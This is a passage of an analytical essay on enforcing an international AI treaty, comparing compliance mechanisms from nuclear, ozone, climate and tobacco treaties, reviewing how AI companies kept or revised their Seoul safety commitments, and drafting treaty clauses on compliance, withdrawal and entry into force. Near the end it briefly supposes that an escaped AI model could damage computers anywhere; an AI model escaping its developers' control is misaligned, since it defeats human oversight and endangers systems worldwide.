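The Convention on Nuclear Safety has no penalties. It relies on regulators' wish to look competent in front of other regulators. Its review meetings take place at least every three years and follow a fixed sequence:

1. Each government submits a national report several months before the meeting.
2. Other governments read it and send written questions, which the reporting government answers in writing.
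3. The parties divide into country groups, each of which mixes states with many reactors and states with few or none.
4. Each state presents its report to its group and takes further questions.
5. The group records good practices and the challenges the state still faces.
6. The full meeting agrees a public summary, and the state's next report has to explain what it has done about its challenges.

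Japan went through this peer review process four times before the Fukushima accident of March 2011. Its nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, although Article 8 of the convention requires an effective separation between the two functions. Japan did not set up an independent regulator until September 2012. Peer review can expose such a weakness, but it does not enable other governments to insist on a remedy.

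After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed an amendment to strengthen the rules. It would have required new plants to avoid releases that contaminate land for years, and applied the same objective to improvements at existing plants. The 2014 review meeting sent the proposal to a diplomatic conference, where the United States and Russia opposed it. Critics objected to the cost of upgrading old reactors and warned that slow ratification would leave parties under different rules. An amendment takes effect only after three quarters of the parties have ratified it, and it binds only those that have.

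The conference met in Vienna on 9 February 2015, found no consensus and adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. Under this non-binding declaration, new plants should meet an objective close to the Swiss one, but owners of existing plants need only make "reasonably practicable" improvements. The parties still agreed to cover its principles in their national reports, so from 2017 other parties could question them about a standard they had refused to make binding. An AI treaty could use the same reporting arrangement for technical safety standards that governments accept in principle but will not ratify.

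### The ozone procedure and Russia

The Montreal Protocol's procedure goes further. Its Implementation Committee has ten member states, two from each of five regions. A case can begin when one party submits evidence about another, the secretariat notices a problem in the data, or a party reports that it cannot comply despite its best efforts. The committee seeks an explanation and a plan, then makes recommendations to the meeting of all parties. That meeting can offer help, issue a caution or suspend rights under the protocol, including rights to trade and to funding.

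Russia's case tested this procedure. Industrialised countries had to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996, apart from a few exempt uses. In May 1995 Russia announced that it and several neighbours could not meet the deadline, and asked for more time. The committee treated the statement as a formal submission, although Russia had not filed one, and asked for data and a timetable.

In December 1995 the parties supported international funding for Russia's phase-out but tied it to better data and steady progress. They also restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals to a group of former Soviet states. The other parties adopted the decision over Russia's objection. Funding came mainly through the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects, and donors later paid Russian factories to close their production lines. Russia stopped making CFCs in December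 2000, almost five years late.

Both money and pressure contributed to the outcome. Russia wanted the funding, and donors could withhold the next instalment if it did not supply data. The export limits protected other countries' producers from cheap Russian chemicals, although smuggling continued. But Russian industry had also shrunk in the 1990s, which reduced demand for CFCs, so the procedure was not the only cause. The Russian government also admitted its problem, whereas a government that secretly allowed a banned training run would have no such reason to come forward.

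### The Paris Agreement's committee

Under the Kyoto Protocol, an industrialised country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up the excess, plus 30 per cent, in the next period. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin. In December 2011 it announced that it would leave the protocol, and so never faced the penalty.

The Paris Agreement's compliance committee must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It has twelve expert members: two from each of the five UN regions, one from the least developed countries and one from small island states. The committee must open a case when a party has no current emissions target or has not filed a required report. It may also open a case when the information a party reports is persistently inconsistent, but only with that party's consent.

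The committee starts with a dialogue with the party concerned. It can then connect the party with sources of money and expertise, recommend an action plan and publish a finding of fact when documents are missing. If it cannot reach consensus, it decides by a three-quarters vote, so no single member can protect a government by withholding consent. It may not examine whether a target is ambitious enough or penalise a country that misses it. Its letters may have hastened some of the late transparency reports, though many might have come anyway.

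The automatic trigger is the most useful part of this design for AI. Diplomats dislike accusing friendly governments, and under the Paris rules a case can start without one government accusing another. A missing safety notice could also start a case automatically.

### Where the Council of Europe convention stands

The Council of Europe's AI convention has the mildest instrument in the table. Under Article 23, the conference of the parties identifies problems in applying the convention, makes recommendations on its interpretation and helps to settle disputes amicably. It can restrict a state's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled that state for serious violations of human rights or the rule of law, but not if the state has only neglected its duties on AI. Article 29 provides only for settling disputes by negotiation or other agreed means, so no state can take another to court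 under the convention without the other's consent.

Article 26 is firmer, but it concerns oversight within each country. Every party must set up or designate at least one body to oversee compliance, and must give it independence, powers, expertise and money. A well-funded national regulator could achieve more than an international committee, but it may have few rules to apply to private companies if its country has chosen looser measures for them.

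In *Anchoring Global AI Governance*, a December 2025 GPPi policy brief, Hoxtell warns that states' practice will drift from their commitments unless the conference adds credible ways to check compliance. The brief recommends that the EU press for published compliance reports and a review of each country's implementation. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within twelve months of the convention's entry into force, so the first few parties will decide much of this. In an earlier study, Hoxtell noted that a high disclosure standard could deter states that have not yet ratified. The convention has only one ratification so far, so the first parties will be under strong pressure to avoid deterring others.

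### Should a treaty help or punish?

In "On Compliance" (1993), the American international law scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most governments intend to keep the treaties they sign. Governments usually fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack money or skilled officials, or social and economic change takes time. Penalties fix none of these problems and are expensive to impose, and powerful countries mostly use them against weak ones. The treaty's institutions should therefore clarify the rules, expose problems through reporting, and help states correct them.

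George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in a 1996 article, "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" They accepted that compliance is generally high but attributed this to most treaties requiring little change in behaviour. A government that promises only what it would have done anyway will always comply. A "deeper" treaty, one that requires a larger change, gives each government more to gain by cheating and so needs stronger enforcement. High compliance without penalties is therefore poor evidence that penalties are unnecessary, because states may have avoided treaties that would need them.

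Both sides can cite the ozone regime. Russia lacked money and asked for help, as the Chayeses would expect, but donors and trade limits gave it reasons to comply. The steady increase in biological weapons returns after training and a better online platform also supports the Chayeses. But those returns require little of governments and do not restrain any weapons programme, so the increase is also consistent with Downs and colleagues' argument.

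The disagreement matters most for duties that put a country at a disadvantage against its rivals. A small state may fail to comply because it has no one who can assess a model, and a fine will not fix that. Training will not deter a state that has excellent experts but lets its leading developer break a limit to stay ahead. A treaty that contains both reporting duties and limits on development will therefore need both technical help and penalties.

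### When cheating pays

Breaches become harder to deter as a treaty becomes more ambitious. Suppose a government gains G by breaking a rule, the other parties detect the breach with probability p, and the government faces a penalty of F if caught. If it keeps its gain even when caught, it benefits on average from cheating whenever G is greater than p × F. To deter cheating, the penalty must exceed G/p.

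The figures below are invented, in millions of dollars.

| Duty | Gain from a breach (G) | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty needed, if certain to follow | Penalty needed, if it follows half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File a half-yearly report | 5 | 100% | 5 | 10 |
| Require tests before release | 60 | 60% | 100 | 200 |
| Keep training below a limit | 600 | 30% | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Avoiding public embarrassment might be worth 5 million dollars to a government, so reporting duties may need no formal penalty. It is unlikely to be worth 2 billion, which is the penalty needed to offset the gain from secretly exceeding the training limit. A government that did so would gain 600 million and have a 30% chance of being penalised, so a penalty of 1 billion would cost it only 300 million on average.

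The last column accounts for the fact that governments may hesitate to punish an ally or a major trading partner, even after a proven breach. If they act only half the time, the penalty has to double. Better detection allows smaller penalties. Raising p from 30 to 60 per cent for the training limit would halve the necessary penalty to 1 billion, which governments might find easier to agree on.

Detection also produces false alarms. Suppose twenty states host large training runs and two of them cheat. Inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of flagging each cheater and a 5 per cent chance of flagging each honest state. On average they flag 0.6 cheaters and 0.9 honest states, so 60 per cent of the states they flag are honest. A committee therefore has to investigate before anyone imposes a penalty, however urgent the case looks.

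The formula leaves out reputation, future cooperation and the chance that a rival will cheat in return, all of which can restrain a government. Fear that a rival is already cheating has the opposite effect, because it makes restraint look riskier. In AI, that fear may matter more than the direct gain from a breach.

### What studies of treaties have found

The largest attempt to measure whether treaties work is a 2022 review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. They searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records, as Hoffman recounts on the Democracy Without Borders website, and found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers, that only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters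 and security had no measurable effect overall.

The review also found that, in the treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were associated with better results, but complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules were not. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that such a treaty is unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. If they are right, most of the clauses discussed so far would achieve little on their own.

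There are good reasons to doubt such a strong conclusion. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, written by a member of the review team, reports that only about 82 of the 224 studies gave enough detail for their results to be pooled. The team converted those results into Z-statistics, which measure how clearly an effect differs from zero. A Z-statistic grows with the amount of data as well as the size of the effect, so a tiny effect in a huge dataset can produce a higher value than a large effect in a small one. The pooled outcomes also ranged from trade flows to child labour, and an average across them can hide treaties that worked well.

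Governments also choose which treaties have enforcement. They may accept penalties mainly where they already intend to cooperate, in which case the effects of that intention would be wrongly attributed to the penalties. It is also unclear how severe enforcement has to be. The review's protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" as enforcement alongside fines and legal penalties, while the later summary gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples.

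Statistical bias can also make treaties look more effective than they are. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, argue that recent studies crediting human rights treaties with improvements may have failed to allow for long-term trends. If human rights were already improving, countries would look better after ratification whether or not the treaty had any effect. The review gives good reason not to assume that a treaty works because many states joined it, but it is weaker evidence that any particular clause is useless.

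Tobacco is a better test in one respect, because researchers have decades of data on consumption, the framework convention's main target. In *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) used figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries that account for over 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption. World consumption per adult had been falling since about 1985, and they found no significant change in the rate of decline after governments adopted the convention in 2003.

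Hoffman and colleagues also forecast what cigarette consumption would have been without the convention, using data on each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and human development. By 2013 adults in rich countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, but those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more. They suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker rules. AI developers could do something similar if only some states regulated them.

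The method behind this null result could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction. In 2008 world consumption was about 150 cigarettes per adult above the forecast, but the gap would have had to reach 364 to fall outside the forecast's 95 per cent range. Rising incomes were also making cigarettes more affordable in many countries at the time. The convention could influence countries that had not joined it, so the study had no unaffected group for comparison.

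A later study by Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached the opposite conclusion. It compared smoking trends before and after ratification in 170 countries and estimated that after ten years there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than earlier trends implied. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.4 to 47.6 million, so the true effect could be very small. The main result excludes China, where smoking among young people rose after ratification. Countries that also raised tobacco taxes substantially did about twice as well as the others, which suggests that national measures produced much of the effect.

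The two studies also disagree about where smoking fell faster. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement among young people in the poorest countries and a slower decline in rich ones. They measured the number and share of young smokers, while Hoffman and colleagues measured cigarettes per adult, so both may be right. An expert group that visited several countries for *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* credited the convention with a major contribution to national policy. A treaty can produce many laws and only a modest change in behaviour, especially if governments enforce those laws poorly.

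### How AI companies have kept their Seoul promises

AI has no treaty record to study yet, but it has voluntary commitments, and experience with such commitments elsewhere is not encouraging. In 2010 the WHO adopted a voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad. Four years later, researchers questioned informants in four rich countries for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice*, and most reported that the code had brought no significant change in policy.

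At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. They promised to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish frameworks explaining how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do this. The frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

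By December 2025, only twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an American research group that tests AI models. The eight without one included MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, the three Chinese signatories named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the frameworks, so fewer than half of the signatories had published such conditions.

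The published frameworks are often vague, and phrases such as "may consider" make it hard to show that a company has broken its framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere's lowest, at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent. The benchmark is demanding for a young industry, and the scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did.

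The most recent assessment, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), traced commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent, weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, those 230 make up just under half of the total.

Where a company published an account of its revision, 64 per cent of the material changes were not described there in enough detail for a reader to identify them. For 30 per cent, the account did not mention even the general type of commitment that had changed. Google DeepMind, for example, had used a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress to illustrate its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It removed that example, and its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

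These percentages should be read with some caution because Zhu used AI models to help classify the changes and check the results, and no second person coded them independently. The models' classifications agreed well on whether a commitment had weakened but less well on whether the company had properly announced the change. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the people who write these accounts may simply focus on what is new.

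*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House? (2025)* scored sixteen companies on how well they had kept promises made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74.4 per cent, and the other ten averaged 40.7 per cent. Membership may help, but the forum also attracts companies with large safety teams and close public attention, which could also explain the higher scores.

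| Seoul promise | What outsiders can check today | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Whether it exists, and how it has changed if someone kept the old versions | Whether staff follow it |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | How precise the thresholds are | Whether an unreleased model has crossed one |
| Assess risks before release | Published results, and independent tests of released models | Unpublished tests and how hard the testers tried |
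| Stop if the risk stays too high | Whether the framework says when the company would stop | Whether that point has arrived and what managers decided |

Two jurisdictions have begun to turn such promises into law. The EU's code of practice requires signatories to send each revised framework to the AI Office within five business days, with a changelog. California requires large developers to publish a materially changed framework and a justification within 30 days. It can also fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. By the earlier formula, a single $1 million fine with an even chance of detection would deter only breaches worth less than $500,000 (0.5 × $1 million), a trivial sum for a leading developer.

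Zhu proposes that companies should have to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A treaty could require parties to make this a legal duty. Regulators would need little technical skill to enforce it, because they could compare the list with the old and new texts.

### A procedure for an AI treaty

The following clause combines the automatic trigger of the Paris Agreement with the help and penalties of the Montreal Protocol:

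1. "The Compliance Committee shall open a case when a Party reports its own difficulty, when another Party submits evidence of a breach, or when the Secretariat finds that a required law, notice or report is missing."
2. "The Party concerned shall reply within 21 days. The Committee shall publish its findings within 60 days of that reply or, if there is none, of the deadline for it. It shall decide by three quarters of its members if it cannot reach consensus."
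3. "If the Party lacks the means to comply, the Committee shall agree with it a dated plan and the help it needs."
4. "If the Party misses the dates in its plan, or had the means to comply and did not, its access to confidential information and its imports of advanced AI chips from other Parties shall be suspended 14 days after the Committee so finds, unless three quarters of the other Parties vote against suspension."
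5. "Where training has begun in breach of this Convention, the Committee may within 72 hours call on the Party to halt it until the case is closed."

The voting rule in paragraph 4 addresses governments' reluctance to punish each other. It would take most of the members to block a penalty, whereas under the usual rule a few friendly governments could do so. The WTO uses a more extreme version, in which members adopt a panel's report unless all of them agree to reject it.

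Suppose a state lets a three-month training run start on 20 April, during the 60-day standstill described earlier, and the committee opens a case the next day. The state's reply is due on 12 May, the findings by 11 July and the suspension by 25 July, but the run would finish on 20 July. Without the quick call to halt in paragraph 5, the procedure could only punish the state for the run. Even with that call, a determined government could carry on, though it could no longer claim to have misunderstood the rules.

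The suspension would also affect states very unequally. A country that imports all its advanced chips could lose the means to train its next model. The United States, whose companies design most of these chips, would lose little from an import ban, and China is building up its own supply. To put pressure on either country, other parties would have to rely mainly on access to their own markets and on how much both governments value the warnings and test results they receive through the treaty.

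## Bringing states in and keeping them in

The parties to a treaty can penalise only states that currently belong to it. How easily a government can join or leave depends on the final clauses, which negotiators often copy from an earlier treaty in the last days of the talks. In an AI treaty, these clauses will largely determine whether it ever covers the states that host frontier developers.

### The final clauses

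| Choice | Council of Europe AI convention | Climate convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Member states, the EU and states that took part in the talks; others by unanimous consent of the parties | Any UN member, and regional organisations such as the EU | Any party to the 1985 ozone convention |
| Entry into force | Five ratifications, three of them from member states | Fifty ratifications | Eleven ratifications, by states with two-thirds of 1986 world consumption |
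| Reservations | None, except one for federal states | None | None |
| Withdrawal | At any time, on about three months' notice | After three years, on a year's notice | After four years, on a year's notice |
| Amendment | Every party must accept it | Three quarters must ratify; it binds only those that do | Two thirds must ratify; parties can tighten existing limits for everyone without ratification |

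A treaty open to "all states" would leave out Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. China would reject any wording that treated Taiwan as a state. Trade and fisheries negotiators have avoided this problem by using other terms. Taiwan joined the WTO in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", and it takes part in the Pacific tuna commission as a "fishing entity". An AI treaty could similarly let a customs territory accept the duty to report chip exports.

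Villalobos and Maas note that most protocols are open only to parties to the parent convention, though some treaties let outsiders join later agreements. The United States has never ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, but in 2002 it ratified two of its protocols, on child soldiers and on the sale of children. A protocol on AI incidents that was open to non-parties would similarly let the United States join without ratifying the framework convention. It would also let other governments accept only the part they like, so drafters should open a protocol to non-parties only if it is useful on its own.

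A ban on reservations can still leave states room to vary their commitments. The Council of Europe's convention allows only one reservation, which lets a federal state fit its duties to the division of powers between its central and regional governments. But the parties also make declarations about private companies, which serve much the same purpose as reservations. According to the Treaty Database, Norway declared on signing that it "shall apply" the convention's principles and obligations to companies, a much firmer promise than Ukraine's. The US Senate dislikes bans on reservations because it often attaches conditions to its consent. An AI treaty could allow reservations to the article on dispute settlement but not to the articles on notices and incidents.

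The Council of Europe's amendment rule lets any one party block a change, which may work with six parties but probably not with forty. The climate convention's rule avoids the veto but can leave parties with different obligations. Both procedures are too slow for technical limits, which is a reason to put those limits in an annex.

### How a party leaves

A short withdrawal period lets a state escape a treaty's limits quickly. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The training run imagined earlier would take about three months, so a government could give notice, let a developer prepare, and start the run as soon as the withdrawal took effect.

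Longer notice periods give governments time to change their minds. The statute of the International Criminal Court requires a year's notice. South Africa and the Gambia both gave notice in 2016 and revoked it in early 2017, the Gambia after a change of president. A notice of withdrawal is sometimes the start of a negotiation. Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, argues that several distinctive African withdrawal practices are often meant to preserve the continuity of states' obligations.

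The way a state joins a treaty also affects how easily it leaves. President Obama accepted the Paris Agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate, which was possible partly because its emissions targets were not legally binding. American officials had insisted on changing one "shall" to "should" in the last hours of the talks to keep it that way. But later presidents could also act alone, and the United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026. Drafters who avoid the need for a two-thirds Senate vote make American membership more likely but less stable.

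### Entry into force: counting states or counting computing power

The Council of Europe convention's entry into force depends on how many states ratify it, regardless of how much AI they host. Now that the EU has ratified, Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino could bring it into force. A low threshold lets the treaty's institutions start work early, but it may give an impression of progress when none of the main developers' home states has joined.

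To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement each needed 55 ratifications, from countries that together accounted for 55 per cent of emissions. The United States had 36.1 per cent of the emissions counted under Kyoto and Russia had 17.4 per cent, so the other countries, with 46.5 per cent, needed at least one of the two to ratify. Under Paris, which used global emissions, China had about 20 per cent and the United States about 18 per cent, so the other countries could have met the threshold with their 62 per cent even if both had refused.

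If a treaty needs states that together hold T per cent of some total, any state with more than 100 − T per cent has a veto. At a threshold of 55 per cent, any state with more than 45 per cent has one.

An AI treaty could apply the same test to computing power. In this invented example, State A hosts 50 per cent of the world's advanced AI computing capacity, State B 20 per cent, State C 10 per cent and all other states together 20 per cent. The table assumes that every state not named in a column ratifies.

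| Share needed | Without A (50% left) | Without B (80% left) | Without A and B (30% left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | In force | In force | In force |
| 45% | In force | In force | Blocked |
| 55% | Blocked | In force | Blocked |
| 85% | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

At a threshold of 55 per cent, only A has a veto, so B has less influence over the final text. At 45 per cent, neither can block the treaty alone, but A could bring it into force with only small states, if enough of them ratified. At 85 per cent, both have a veto. This highest threshold suits a limit on training, because neither rival is likely to accept one unless the other does, but it would be a poor rule for incident notices, which help even a small group.

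Public estimates put the real American share well above half, so the 55 per cent test would give the United States a veto. The treaty also has to fix a date for measuring the shares. If A increased its capacity by half while the others' capacity stayed the same, its share would rise from 50 to 60 per cent (75 out of 125), which would give it a veto even at the 45 per cent threshold. A list of shares annexed to the treaty on adoption would prevent this. The list should count the chips in each state's territory, even those owned by foreign companies, because the host state has to regulate them.

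Drafters should not simply name the states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty lists 44 states that must all ratify, and thirty years later it is still not in force.

### Why the Montreal trade ban worked

From 1990, parties to the Montreal Protocol could not import the listed chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export the chemicals to them. In 1993 most parties also stopped importing refrigerators, air conditioners and other goods that contained the chemicals. A non-party could still trade if it showed that it met the protocol's limits. This exemption made the ban easier to defend under trade law, which generally forbids governments from treating the same product differently based on where it comes from.

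The ban worked partly because the main producing countries had joined and outsiders needed either their chemicals or their markets. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, joined in 1992 and is often cited as an example. Enforcing the ban required little sacrifice from the parties, since it also protected their industries from competitors that did not have to pay for substitutes. That made the threat believable, and almost every country joined before the ban did much damage to trade.

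The ban also became stronger as membership grew. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country buys 10 billion dollars' worth of a product each year and would pay 20 per cent more to replace any supplier it lost. Staying outside the treaty saves it 1 billion. If the treaty's members supply 30 per cent of its purchases, a ban costs it 600 million, so it stays out. If they supply 90 per cent, the ban costs 1.8 billion, so it joins. The first members matter so much because, in this example, joining pays only once members supply more than half of the country's purchases.

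Financial aid also helped bring countries in. Developing countries had ten extra years to meet the limits, but China and India refused to join without help paying for substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with up to 80 million more if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's committee, and a decision needs a majority in each group. The ban and the fund were introduced within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

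### Could AI chips or services play that part?

Advanced chips, like ozone-depleting chemicals, come from a few suppliers. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips, Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A treaty that included these suppliers could offer its parties reliable access to chips and deny it to outsiders. Countries that want large data centres but make no advanced chips, such as the Gulf states, India and Brazil, would have good reason to join.

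The treaty could not use most of this leverage unless the United States joined, and the United States already uses chips for its own purposes. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations affected American companies. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership on chip supply with Japan, South Korea and other allies. A government that joined a strict AI treaty against American wishes might therefore lose access to chips rather than gain it.

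A ban would also affect China less than the ozone measures did. The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, which has encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that China has built the world's fastest supercomputer entirely from domestic chips. Chips also last for years, so a country that loses its supply can keep using the ones it has.

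AI services can be cut off in minutes, but outsiders could turn to models that anyone can download. The same article describes Kimi K3, an open-source model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, as a match for the top American models. Even if it lags somewhat, it would be good enough for most customers, and nobody could recall the copies already downloaded. A ban on goods made with unregulated AI would be even harder to enforce, because customs officers could not tell which model wrote a piece of software. The ozone parties considered a similar ban on goods made with ozone-depleting chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and concluded in 1993 that it was not feasible.

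Market access is a better way to influence companies from large states. Macron proposed making it conditional on agreement to the Paris Call's principles, which would matter to any developer with European customers. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme uses the same idea. Both should copy the Montreal Protocol's exemption for non-parties that follow its rules. A Chinese or American developer that passed the required tests could then sell its models even if its government stayed out of the treaty. This would achieve part of the treaty's purpose, but governments could not count on prompt incident notices from the developer's home state.

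Market access gives poorer countries little reason to join, since few of them export AI. A fund modelled on the Montreal Protocol's could pay for regulators, testing staff and computing time. In February 2026 Guterres asked for a voluntary global fund of 3 billion dollars for AI skills, data and computing power. Fixed contributions would be more dependable than voluntary ones, and shared control of the fund would make it more attractive to the countries it is meant to help.

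### Washington, Beijing and the developing countries

The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention in 2024, under President Biden. GPPi thinks ratification under President Trump is highly unlikely and warns that other states may follow the US example. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI. That position rules out an agency with power over American companies, but not necessarily an agreement to exchange warnings. On the same visit to the UN, Trump proposed an AI system for checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons.

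China, which had no part in the Council of Europe talks, has started its own organisation. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* reports that when China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, a Chinese official said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and ten African and twelve Asian countries.

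Eight more countries signed two weeks later, including Georgia, Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, according to the Chinese state broadcaster 央视新闻 (2026) in *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*. 曹 and 孙 (2026) report in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* that 38 countries had signed by November, when China became the first to ratify. China's ratification decision, made by the standing committee of its parliament (全国人民代表大会常务委员会, 2026), is one sentence long and contains no reservation. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement and told its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Казаков (2026) in *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

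*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the organisation's principles as the purposes of the UN Charter, "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", and a people-centred approach. The organisation aims to promote cooperation and keep AI development beneficial, safe and fair. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), from the state broadcaster 央视新闻, reports that the agreement also covers the organisation's functions, structure, voting and membership. The first priority will be training, joint research and wider access to AI for developing countries. The second is to match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and the third is to support the UN's role.

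These official accounts do not mention any duty to test models, report incidents or limit training. The broadcaster adds that membership will not unnecessarily constrain a country's AI development or affect its cooperation with others. So far, the organisation looks more like a development club than a safety regime. That makes it easy to join, and members can still join a UN convention. Georgia has signed both the Shanghai agreement and the Council of Europe's convention.

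China presents the organisation as an answer to developing countries' complaints. Its foreign ministry has said the proposal reflects the aspirations of the Global South, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). A Chinese newspaper commentary, 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), argues that these countries are badly under-represented in AI governance. The complaint is fair, since most of the Global South could not take part in the Council of Europe talks, though China has an interest in making it. Developing countries also want money and equipment. In April 2025, African governments meeting in Kigali proposed a $60 billion African AI fund. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that China has promised to fund 5,000 AI research projects, with training programmes and cooperation centres.

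A UN convention would thus have to compete with an organisation that offers help and appears to ask for little in return. It could do so by offering a vote on the rules, warnings about dangerous models, and a say in how frontier developers behave, none of which the Shanghai organisation provides. Most of the duties proposed so far would place little burden on countries with no AI industry. But if the first draft contained only safety rules and left benefits to a later protocol, many governments would reasonably doubt that the protocol would ever be adopted.

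### A small group or every state

Supporters of a small group of states point out that only a few host frontier developers, so a few signatures could cover nearly all of the most dangerous training. Small groups can also move fast. In the summer of 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks to finish a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened it to all states, and more than a hundred signed within months. It entered into force that October.

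However, the three governments had argued about a test ban for years, and they dropped the hardest part, underground tests, to get an agreement. France and China, the states most likely to test next, stayed out. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. A small AI treaty would have the same weakness if a state with a rising AI industry felt that its rivals had written the rules to keep it behind.

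The case for universal membership rests partly on this resentment and partly on practical need. Companies can move data centres to states outside a treaty, and an escaped model can damage computers anywhere, so every country needs a channel for warnings. But a negotiation among more than 190 governments gives reluctant ones many chances to weaken the text, particularly if decisions require consensus. A club of democracies could agree more easily, but it would leave out China, and at present the United States probably would not join either.

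Different parts of one treaty can start with different groups. A drafter could write:

1. "This Convention is open to all States and to regional organisations with powers over its subject. It enters into force 90 days after the twentieth ratification."
2. "The limits on training in Part IV take effect when Parties that host 85 per cent of the computing capacity listed in Annex V have accepted them."
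3. "No Party may make a reservation to the articles on notices and incidents."
4. "A Party may withdraw on twelve months' notice. It remains bound in respect of any training run that began before its withdrawal took effect, and shall continue to protect confidential information."

Twenty states could then begin exchanging warnings and building a secretariat without waiting for the United States or China. With the invented shares above, the limits would start only when both A and B had accepted them, so neither would have to stop alone. The risk is that one of them never accepts. States that are ready could still apply the limits provisionally among themselves, as the law of treaties allows. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the WTO replaced it in 1995.
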